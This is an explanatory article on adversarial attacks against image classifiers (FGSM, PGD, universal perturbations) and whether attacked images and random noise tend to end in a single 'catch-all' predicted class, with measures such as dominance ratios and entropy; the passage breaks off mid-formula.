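# Catch-all output classes: why strong adversarial attacks and random noise can end in one predicted class

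## Background: classifiers, attack budgets and unfamiliar inputs

A catch-all output class is a label that an image classifier gives to most inputs unlike anything in its training data. Interest in the idea comes from two observations. When an attacker alters photographs strongly enough to make a network misclassify them, the network sometimes gives them all the same wrong label, whatever they originally showed. A network also often gives most images of pure random noise a single label. If the label is the same in both cases, it may be something like the network's default output.

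### From an image to a label

To a neural network, a picture is a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel if the picture is grey, three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Researchers usually scale the values so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the rest of the computation into two stages. All the layers except the last turn the image $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for $m$ classes, and they can be any numbers, negative ones included. The last stage, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities:

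$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $p_i$ sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

If a three-class network gives an image logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Subtracting 10 from each logit makes all three strongly negative but doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Low logits for every class might be a useful sign that the image fits none of them, but the softmax probabilities don't preserve this information.

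A classifier with a fixed list of labels must assign one of them even to an unfamiliar input. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, compares such a classifier with a child who has learned to tell squares from diamonds. A child shown a circle or white noise will probably say that it is neither. A network with only two outputs cannot give that answer. Training divides the whole space of possible images between the two classes, including the parts that contain no squares or diamonds.

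Training examples cover almost none of the possible inputs. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and a typical training set for images of that size has 60,000 examples. The network also assigns a label to every other possible image, and that label depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned from the examples. A user can distrust a prediction whose top probability is low. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the categories "rubbish class" examples, and would like a classifier to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for such inputs. Even then, some class has a slightly higher probability than the rest and becomes the label.

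### Three datasets

Most of the evidence on catch-all classes comes from networks trained on one of three collections of labelled images.

- MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. Random guessing scores 10%.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Random guessing again scores 10%.
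- ImageNet, in the version that *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes, has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, among them "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase". Random guessing scores 0.1%.

The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 images of each of its ten classes. A network that predicted "frog" for every image would score exactly 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two, which is one reason published results on attacks often don't show whether the errors are concentrated in one class.

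### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ is a successful adversarial perturbation if the network's highest-scoring class for $x + \delta$ differs from $y$ and $\delta$ belongs to a set of allowed changes. That set usually contains every change whose size is at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the perturbation budget.

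Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so many small changes add up, and a few large ones can use the whole budget.

L-infinity and L2 budgets allow different changes to an image. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. However, the L2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by half the full range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Where no norm is given, "budget" means an L-infinity budget.

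Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to make the network predict a class the attacker picked in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Only untargeted attacks can reveal much about a catch-all class, because in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the target class. Even untargeted attacks are limited, because an attack on an image that really belongs to the catch-all class succeeds only if the network predicts another class.

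Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can still use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples against a substitute model and then trying them on the real one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that this often works even when the two models have different architectures and training data.

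### The one-step attack and the iterated attack

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the altered image $x'$ in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, which training minimizes, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. For classifiers the loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, $+1$ or $-1$, so FGSM moves every value in the image up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. The targeted version replaces $y$ with the desired class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that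 class.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the main tool of their study:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

Here $k$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the size of one step. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest permitted value. Implementations normally also keep the values between 0 and 1. The attacker often starts from a random point within the budget and may run the attack several times from different points.

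PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved path, which FGSM cannot. The difference is large at moderate budgets. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained an MNIST network that kept 60% accuracy under FGSM and 32% under PGD at a budget of 0.15. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test of a network, since its inventors never meant it as a strong attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

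An attack budget is the largest change an attack is allowed to make, and an attack may stay well under it. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD with 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a value at most 0.2 from its random starting point even when the budget is 0.3. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore differ in strength.

Neither formula names a wrong class for the image to end in. Working out the gradient for cross-entropy and softmax shows what decides the matter:

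$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

Each wrong class $j$ adds a push that raises its own logit relative to the correct one, weighted by $p_j$, the probability the network already assigns to that class. The leading wrong class therefore gets the largest weight, and with PGD its lead can grow from step to step.

Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every wrong class and keeping the closest. The closest wrong class differs between images, so one might expect the attack to scatter them, with cats becoming dogs and trucks becoming automobiles. If images of many kinds ended in one class, that would be surprising and would call for an explanation in the network itself. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. This does not show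 whether the runs ended in the same class, because a high loss means only that the correct label has become improbable, whichever label has replaced it.

### How large is a large budget?

An ordinary digital image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change on a 0-to-1 scale is 1/255, or about 0.004. Attack budgets are usually a few times that size. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers chose these budgets so that the image's true label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues describe budgets at the large end of the range.

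| Budget | Steps out of 255 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 (0.016) | 4 | Usual budget for ImageNet |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 8 | Usual budget for CIFAR-10; barely visible |
| 0.2 | 51 | Most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable |
| 0.3 | about 77 | People can often still read MNIST digits |
| 0.5 | about 128 | Any image can become uniformly grey |

Changes that are barely visible to people can still be easy for software to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks with a budget of 8/255 are already unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs catch nearly all the altered images. MNIST tolerates much larger budgets than CIFAR-10 because its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a change of 0.3 leaves the two distinguishable.

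The last row follows from arithmetic. No value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every value to 0.5 and turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle. Any network, with or without a catch-all class, would then give all the photographs the same label because it receives the same input each time. FGSM and PGD are not designed to produce grey images, but results from budgets close to 0.5 still need careful interpretation.

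The number used to state an attack budget also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same step is about 0.004.

### Unfamiliar inputs and noise images

Once a budget is large enough to make a picture unrecognisable, it makes little sense to speak of the correct label. The picture is now an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input, meaning that it comes from a different probability distribution than the training images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the term this way and applies it to both photographs from other datasets and artificial noise.

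*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) connects attacked images with noise. It describes natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. A perturbation will probably push an image off this surface, and larger perturbations push it further, until only noise is left. If that is right, strong attacks and noise generators both give the network inputs far from the surface.

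There is a reason to doubt part of this picture. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean noise has, on average, no overlap with any fixed direction in the image space, whereas an attacker picks the perturbation because it lines up with the network's weights. An attacked image can therefore look like static to a person and still carry a strong, organised signal for the network.

"Noise" also refers to several kinds of image. In a uniform noise image, each colour value of each pixel is drawn independently, with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely. Liang and colleagues make Gaussian noise images by drawing each value from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipping anything outside the range to 0 or 1. About 62% of the values end up at exactly 0 or 1, so these images have much harsher contrast than uniform noise. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used a mean of 0, which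 makes about half the values negative, although MNIST pixels cannot be negative. For ImageNet, *In or Out?* (2023) includes Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5, noise in which every colour value is either 0 or 1, and smooth noise.

A network may well treat noise generated in different ways differently. A finding that "noise goes to class X" holds for the method the researchers used, and extending it to noise in general requires further tests.

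### The argument

The case for a catch-all class runs as follows.

1. Strong untargeted attacks send most images to one class.
2. Images of random noise also go mostly to one class.
3. The two classes are the same.
4. So the network has a class it falls back on when it recognises nothing.

Anyone with a trained network can check the first three statements by counting labels. How much a match between the classes proves depends partly on the number of classes, because two labels drawn at random agree one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a thousand on ImageNet. Counting labels cannot establish the conclusion, which gives a reason for the match. Attacks and noise might share a simple feature, such as a fine-grained texture, that the network has learned to associate with one class. The labels would then match even though the network had no general fallback, and a different sort of unfamiliar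 image, such as a blank one, could get a different label.

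## What a catch-all class is and how to measure one

Whether a network has a catch-all class depends on two counts, one of the labels it gives to attacked images and one of the labels it gives to noise. The most frequent label in each count needs its own name so that the two can be compared.

### Dominant label, default class and catch-all class

The dominant label is the class that receives the largest share of a set of attacked images. The term seems to come from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They computed universal perturbations, fixed changes that each make a network misclassify most of the images they are added to. They then drew an arrow from one class to another whenever most perturbed images of the first were classified as the second. For the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the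 arrows in a cluster pointed to the same label, so the paper describes several dominant labels.

Later authors credit them with the discovery but use different names for it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) call it the "dominant label phenomenon" in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, and Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) call it "label dominance" in *FG-UAP*. All of them studied universal perturbations, so applying the term to attacks such as PGD, which compute a new perturbation for every image, widens its meaning.

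Every set of attacked images has a most common predicted label, even if its share is only 11%, so calling that label dominant means little without either a minimum threshold or the share itself. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) call a class dominant only if it wrongly receives more than $1/(m-1)$ of the inputs, where $m$ is the number of classes, and in practice they require at least a third. More than one class can meet this threshold, or none.

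A network's default class is the class it predicts for more than half of random noise images. A network may not have one, and two networks trained on the same dataset can differ. According to *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), an MNIST network labelled most noise images 8, whereas the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues never confidently classified noise as an 8.

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all noise images "bird". "Bird" was the network's default class, though Dai did not use a name for it. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a class the "complementary class". They suggest that the network puts images it cannot easily distinguish into that class, so their term includes an explanation, while "default class" refers only to the result of the count.

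A catch-all class is the class to which a classifier assigns most unfamiliar inputs of several kinds, so the dominant label and the default class are the same. The phrase has no established origin in this literature, and the closest published term is "complementary class".

One of Dai's experiments shows why it matters to test with several kinds of input. Dai trained a network on only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, then gave it noise and images from the other eight classes. The network labelled all the noise "cat", along with 93.1% of the ships, 91.9% of the airplanes and 85.7% of the frogs. But it labelled 72.5% of the horses "dog", probably because horses look more like dogs than cats. So "cat" comes close to being a catch-all class. An untargeted attack could not show whether it is one, because each image in a two-class network has only one possible wrong label.

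### Four things it is not

An attack may turn cats into dogs simply because the two look alike to the network. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which tested universal perturbations on a small image dataset, reports both this pattern and dominant labels. Most confusions stayed within a category, as with cat and dog, but a few labels took in an unusually large number of images. Similarity is a poor explanation if ships and trucks also become dogs. A catch-all class draws images from classes that have little in common with it.

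Goodfellow and colleagues use "rubbish class" for a class of inputs that has no corresponding output in an ordinary classifier, and the network may label one rubbish image "frog" and the next "bird". They credit Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune with reviving the idea in computer vision under the name "fooling images". *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) treats the two names as equivalent and also calls such inputs "non-examples". A catch-all class would be the label that most rubbish images receive.

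A background or null class is an extra output designed as a fallback for rubbish inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adding one was the traditional remedy for such inputs. Roos adds a null class to the $N$ real classes and trains it on images that belong to none of them. The catch-all class in the argument about attacks and noise is a real class, such as "frog". It has thousands of its own training images, and nobody intended it as a fallback.

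Some datasets make this distinction less clear. Vadillo and colleagues worked with recordings of spoken commands, which their network sorted into ten words plus "silence" and "unknown". Under attack, "left" and "unknown" were most often the dominant labels. It is unsurprising that distorted speech is labelled "unknown", but nothing about the word "left" marks it as a fallback.

A network may favour a class because it is common in the training data. If 60% of the training images show cats, "cat" is a sensible guess for an unclear image. On such a dataset, one should compare a label's share of the predictions with its frequency in training before interpreting it. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, 5,000 of them for training (*Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, 2020), so frequency cannot explain why a network trained on the full set favours "bird" or "frog".

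### Measures and their baselines

Let $q_j$ be the fraction of a set of images that a network labels as class $j$. The simplest measure of concentration is the largest $q_j$. Ye and colleagues generalise it to the dominance ratio $D_k$, the combined share of the $k$ most frequent labels, so $D_1$ is the dominant label's share.

Values of $k$ above 1 are useful when a network assigns most images to a few classes. After Ye and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network ResNet-50 with a universal perturbation, the most frequent predicted label accounted for 51% of the images, and the five most frequent accounted for 92%. The network has 1,000 labels to choose from, so this is strong concentration, and $D_1$ alone understates it.

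Entropy takes every class into account:

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$$

Classes that receive no images add nothing to the sum. $H$ is 0 bits if all the images have the same label, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 m$, if the images are spread evenly over all $m$ classes. $H$ is easier to picture as $2^H$, the number of equally used classes that would give the same entropy.

These measures don't identify which class is predicted most often, so they can't show whether attacks and noise end in the same class. To measure this, a researcher first runs a noise test to find the default class, then calculates the default-class rate, which is the share of attacked images that receive that class. If $D_1$ is high and the default-class rate is low, attacks concentrate in a different class from noise.

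The baselines below are the values for labels spread evenly over all classes.

| Measure | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top class, $D_1$ | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the top three, $D_3$ | 30% | 0.3% |
| Share of the top five, $D_5$ | 50% | 0.5% |
| Entropy, $H$ | 3.32 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Default-class rate | 10% | 0.1% |

Small samples look more concentrated than a uniform distribution even when the labels are drawn uniformly at random. If 1,000 images each receive one of 1,000 labels at random, the most frequent label will typically have five or six images (0.5% or 0.6%), and the entropy will be about 9.1 bits. With 100 images, the entropy cannot exceed 6.64 bits, because they can occupy at most 100 classes. These differences matter for weak effects, but not when one class has 90% of the images.

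If an attack sends nearly everything to one class, the default-class rate will be close to either its maximum or zero, so on a ten-class dataset a single match could be chance. Repeating the test on more networks trained on the same data may not give independent evidence, because those networks may share a default class. Dai retrained the CIFAR-10 network from new random weights and also tried other architectures, and noise still went to "bird". Networks trained on different datasets provide a better test.

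Published shares also have different denominators. Ye and colleagues count all the attacked images, whereas Vadillo and colleagues count only the inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. In one of Vadillo and colleagues' tests, 94% of those errors were "left", but the attack changed the prediction for no more than 67% of the inputs in any class. The share of all recordings that the attack turned into "left" was therefore far lower than 94%.

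### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Suppose we run an untargeted attack on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, A and B, using 9,000 test images per network, 900 from each class, and the attack succeeds on every image. A full confusion table would have ten rows for the original classes and ten columns for the predicted labels. In this example, the nine rows for classes other than frog follow the same pattern, so the cat row can represent all nine.

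| Original images | Labelled correctly | Labelled "frog" | Given each other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: 900 cats | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Network A: 900 frogs | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Network B: 900 cats | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Network B: 900 frogs | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Network A spreads each class evenly over the nine wrong labels. Every label therefore receives 100 images from each of nine classes, or 900 in all. Network B labels all 8,100 images of other classes "frog" and spreads the 900 frogs over the remaining labels, 100 to each. Its entropy is

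$$H = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{90} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{90} \approx 0.137 + 0.649 \approx 0.79 \text{ bits}$$

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the top class | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the top three | 30% | 92.2% |
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Default-class rate if noise goes to "frog" | 10% | 90% |
| Default-class rate if noise goes to "bird" | 10% | 1.1% |

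Both networks have the same accuracy, but by the entropy measure network A uses the equivalent of ten classes and network B the equivalent of 1.7. The last two rows show why noise has to be tested separately. Network B's errors are equally concentrated in both cases, but they suggest a catch-all class only if the network also classifies noise as "frog".

Column totals can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose an attack on network C makes it swap similar classes, so that it labels all cats as dogs and all dogs as cats, and does the same with automobiles and trucks, airplanes and ships, deer and horses, and birds and frogs. Each label again receives 900 images, so $D_1$, $D_3$ and the entropy are the same as for network A, whose errors follow no pattern.

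Telling network A from network C requires the rows of the confusion table. A suitable measure is Vadillo and colleagues' "attractor class", a class that receives at least a chosen fraction of another class's inputs, in practice a third. In network B, "frog" attracts all nine other classes. Each label in network C attracts exactly one class, and no label in network A attracts any.

### Why the share stops at 90%

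Network B's 90% is the highest share possible under these conditions. A successful attack on a frog must change its label, so none of the 900 frogs can end up as "frog", which leaves at most 8,100 of the 9,000 images. On a balanced set with $m$ classes, the limit is $1 - 1/m$, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000.

The limit also raises the lowest possible entropy. Even if all the frogs moved into a single second class, the labels would divide 90 to 10, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. An entropy near 0.5 bits on a ten-class set therefore means the predictions are about as concentrated as a fully successful attack can make them.

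If the attack fails on some frogs, the share can go higher. Its limit becomes $1 - (1 - a)/m$, where $a$ is the fraction of frogs that the network still labels correctly. In the extreme case, no attack changes the label of any frog, and the network labels every image "frog". The most complete catch-all class would therefore raise the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 10%. Accuracy broken down by class would reveal the catch-all, because it would be 100% for frogs and 0% for every other class.

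Leaving out the images that belong to the class being measured avoids the problem. Network B then classifies 100% of the remaining images as "frog", compared with one in nine, or 11.1%, if its predictions were spread evenly. The frog images are still worth examining separately, because they show which label the network predicts most often when the attack rules out "frog".

The 90% limit does not apply to universal perturbations, which make the same change to every image and so do not push each one away from its own label. Vadillo and colleagues found that inputs of the dominant class almost always kept their label when perturbed this way.

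## Which class strong attacks end in

The argument for a catch-all class starts from the claim that strong untargeted attacks send most images to one class. This depends heavily on the direction of the attack. A universal perturbation moves every image in the same direction, while FGSM and PGD compute a new direction for each image. Nearly all the published evidence that attacks send most images to one class comes from universal perturbations and closely related attacks.

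### Why the steepest slope wins

Suppose an attack moves an image $x$ along a direction $d$, an array of the same size as the image whose entries all lie between $-1$ and $1$. The attack adds $\varepsilon d$, so no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the network is roughly linear along the way, the logit of class $k$ changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$:

$$z_k(x + \varepsilon d) \approx z_k(x) + \varepsilon s_k, \qquad s_k = \sum_i d_i \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

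The number $s_k$ is the slope of class $k$ along $d$. The starting logit stays fixed while the second term keeps growing, so a class that starts far behind can still win. If class $a$ has a steeper slope than class $b$, it overtakes $b$ at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{z_b(x) - z_a(x)}{s_a - s_b}$$

Once the class with the steepest slope has overtaken all the others, it remains the predicted label however much further the image moves.

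In the invented example below, an attack pushes a picture of a cat along a direction in which the "frog" logit rises fastest.

| Class | Slope | Logit at $\varepsilon = 0$ | Logit at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Logit at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −30 | 5 | 4.1 | −4 |
| Dog | 10 | 4 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Frog | 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

The label changes to "dog" at a budget of 0.025 and to "frog" at about 0.27. A researcher who stopped at the usual CIFAR-10 budget would conclude that attacks exploit the similarity between cats and dogs, and might suspect a catch-all class only after testing budgets up to 0.3.

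Slopes of this size are plausible. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if an attacker gives every entry of $d$ the same sign as the corresponding weight, the slope equals the number of values in the image times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an average size of 0.01 gives a slope of about 31. If the signs in $d$ are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the slope would typically be about 0.6, positive or negative.

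The formula is exact for softmax regression, the simplest classifier with a softmax output. Each logit is $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ a constant, and the slope is $w_k \cdot d$, which does not depend on the image $x$. Images of cats, trucks and ships start with different logits but have the same slopes along a shared direction, so a large enough push takes them all to the same class. Deep networks are only approximately linear, and a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so for them a shared direction makes it likely, but not certain, that all the images end in one class.

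FGSM and PGD can move different images in different directions. In softmax regression, the loss gradient for an image of class $y$ is the sum of $p_j (w_j - w_y)$ over the wrong classes $j$, so it differs between images. If one wrong class $j$ has most of the probability not assigned to $y$, FGSM moves the image along $\mathrm{sign}(w_j - w_y)$. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs $(y, j)$ and so up to 90 directions, each with its own steepest class (the one whose logit rises fastest).

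One class could still be predicted along most of those directions, for example if its weights were much larger than those of the other classes. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, found that the last-layer weight vectors in their networks had similar lengths for all classes, so no class in those networks had an obvious advantage of this kind.

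The two attacks should also behave differently at large budgets. FGSM chooses its direction once, so in the example the predicted class changes from "cat" to "dog" and then to "frog" as the budget grows. With PGD, "dog" has the largest weight in the gradient by the time its score passes that of "cat", so later steps mostly raise "dog" further and "frog" may never become the prediction. If real networks follow this pattern, one large step should produce unrelated labels more often than many small ones, even though PGD is the stronger attack.

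### The logits of a single "4"

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted nearly what the slope formula describes. They took one MNIST image of a 4, computed its FGSM direction, and recorded all ten logits as they moved the image forwards and backwards along that direction. They used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

The plotted logits are visibly made of straight segments. The network labels the image correctly only in a narrow range of $\varepsilon$ near the original image, while the wrong labels are stable over wide ranges. The logits become extreme once the image becomes a rubbish input. The authors concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

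The plot supports the slope account for one image, a 4, and one direction. It can't show whether a 7, moved along its own FGSM direction, would end in the same class as the 4 did.

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave adversarial examples made against a maxout network to a softmax regression model. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks trained on the same data all resembling the same linear classifier. A catch-all class shared by both models would produce high agreement, but so would a tendency to mistake each digit for the one it most resembles. Telling these apart would require counting how often the models predicted each wrong label.

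### One perturbation for every image

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds a universal perturbation by going through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the perturbation, and trims the total back to the size limit. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10/255, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network.

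This procedure doesn't specify a target class, yet GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images one of a few dominant labels. The authors hypothesise that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere, but they didn't measure the regions. The slope account explains the same result without assuming large regions, since a class can have the steepest slope along one direction and still take up little of the space. Random noise is a better test of region size because no attacker chooses its direction.

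The slope account is consistent with GoogLeNet having several dominant labels. A budget of 10/255 is only about 0.04, so many images may not have moved far enough for the class with the steepest slope to overtake the rest. The slopes may also differ between parts of the image space.

Ye and colleagues later measured the concentration in nine ImageNet networks with a stronger attack, FG-UAP. The attack looks for one perturbation, again with a budget of 10/255, that changes the features a network computes just before its logits. It tries to make the angle between each image's original and perturbed features as large as possible, and it uses no class labels. In the table, the three DeiT networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and the other six are convolutional networks.

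| Network | Images whose label changed | Share of the top class | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | 35% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| DeiT-S | 83% | 64% | 74% |
| DeiT-Ti | 93% | 78% | 83% |
| DeiT-B | 86% | 79% | 81% |
| GoogLeNet | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| ResNet-152 | 96% | 86% | 93% |
| VGG16 | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| VGG19 | 98% | 93% | 95% |

Even AlexNet's 35% is far above the 0.1% that each class would receive if the images were spread evenly. The attack changed as many labels on AlexNet as on VGG19, but a smaller share of the images ended in the top class, so an attack's success rate is a poor guide to where the images go.

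At 10/255 a person can still easily recognise the dog or truck in a photograph, so images don't have to become unrecognisable to concentrate in one class. This fits poorly with the idea that the class is a fallback for images with nothing recognisable in them. A strong signal for that class seems a more natural explanation.

### The label of the perturbation itself

Ye and colleagues also gave each network the perturbation alone as input. In all nine cases, the network assigned the perturbation the class it predicted most often for the perturbed images.

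A linear classifier would behave in much the same way. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, then

$$z_k(x + \delta) = z_k(x) + z_k(\delta) - b_k$$

so the logits of the perturbed photograph are those of the photograph plus those of the perturbation, apart from a constant. The photographs' contributions vary from image to image and partly cancel in an average, while the perturbation contributes the same amount every time. In their work on data-free attacks, Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in deep networks: the average logits of the perturbed images were approximately proportional to the logits of the perturbation alone.

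The same group had already found, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), that a network's logits for a perturbed image correlated strongly with its logits for the universal perturbation and only weakly with its logits for the clean image. In their view, the perturbation contains features that the network recognises, and the image, usually described as the signal, behaves like noise added to it.

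In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) calculated the entropy of the activity in each layer of a network. Entropy is low when a few units account for most of the activity. Perturbed and clean images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the entropy of the perturbed images fell towards that of the perturbation alone. The perturbations were targeted, so the researchers chose the final class. The result therefore helps to explain how a shared perturbation overrides an image, but not which class an untargeted one would lead to.

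### Does the class belong to the network or to the attack?

If the dominant label were a network's fallback, different attacks on the same network should end in the same label. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) designed patterns specifically to override the photographs they are added to. They adjusted each pattern until a network's logits for a photograph plus the pattern matched its logits for the pattern alone. On four ImageNet networks, between 78% and 93% of the test images then received the same label as the pattern alone. Repeating a run gave the same class, but changing the photographs used to build the pattern sometimes changed the class. Switching from ImageNet photographs to photographs from COCO, another collection, changed the class for VGG16 from "sock" to "church" and for DenseNet-121 from "carton" to "theater curtain".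 VGG19 stayed with "common iguana" and ResNet-152 with "theater curtain".

The FG-UAP results can also be compared with these, because both papers used pretrained networks from the same software library. FG-UAP sent most images to "brain coral" on both VGG16 and VGG19. Across the two papers, VGG16 has three different dominant labels and VGG19 has two. ResNet-152 is the exception, because its class under FG-UAP is again "theater curtain" (ImageNet class 854).

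An attacker can also choose the class. Ye and colleagues ran FG-UAP on VGG16 with each of ten randomly chosen classes as the target, and between 73% and 84% of images ended in the target class. With "brain coral", the class that the untargeted attack had found, the share was 94%. So "brain coral" is easier to reach than the others, but not by a wide margin. Attacks can push most images into many different classes, so if one attack sends a large share of images to one class, that is weak evidence that the class is special.

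However, "brain coral" was the dominant label for GoogLeNet and both VGG networks. This agreement would be very unlikely if each network drew its label independently from 1,000 classes. But the three networks were trained on the same dataset and may all have learned to associate a similar fine texture with coral, which would explain the agreement at least as well as a shared fallback class.

### A filter instead of a fixed perturbation

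A more recent attack, used in *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), falls between universal and per-image perturbations. It applies a convolutional filter, a small grid of numbers that slides over the image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, and adds the result to the original image. The filter is the same for every image, but the change it produces depends on the image's edges and textures.

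They trained the filters to raise the network's loss, with a penalty on large filter values. They then counted the classes that successful attacks ended in for one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, using filters of 5 by 5 pixels.

They state the strength of the attack as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure that engineers normally use for image compression. If $I_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 here, and MSE is the average squared change to a value, then

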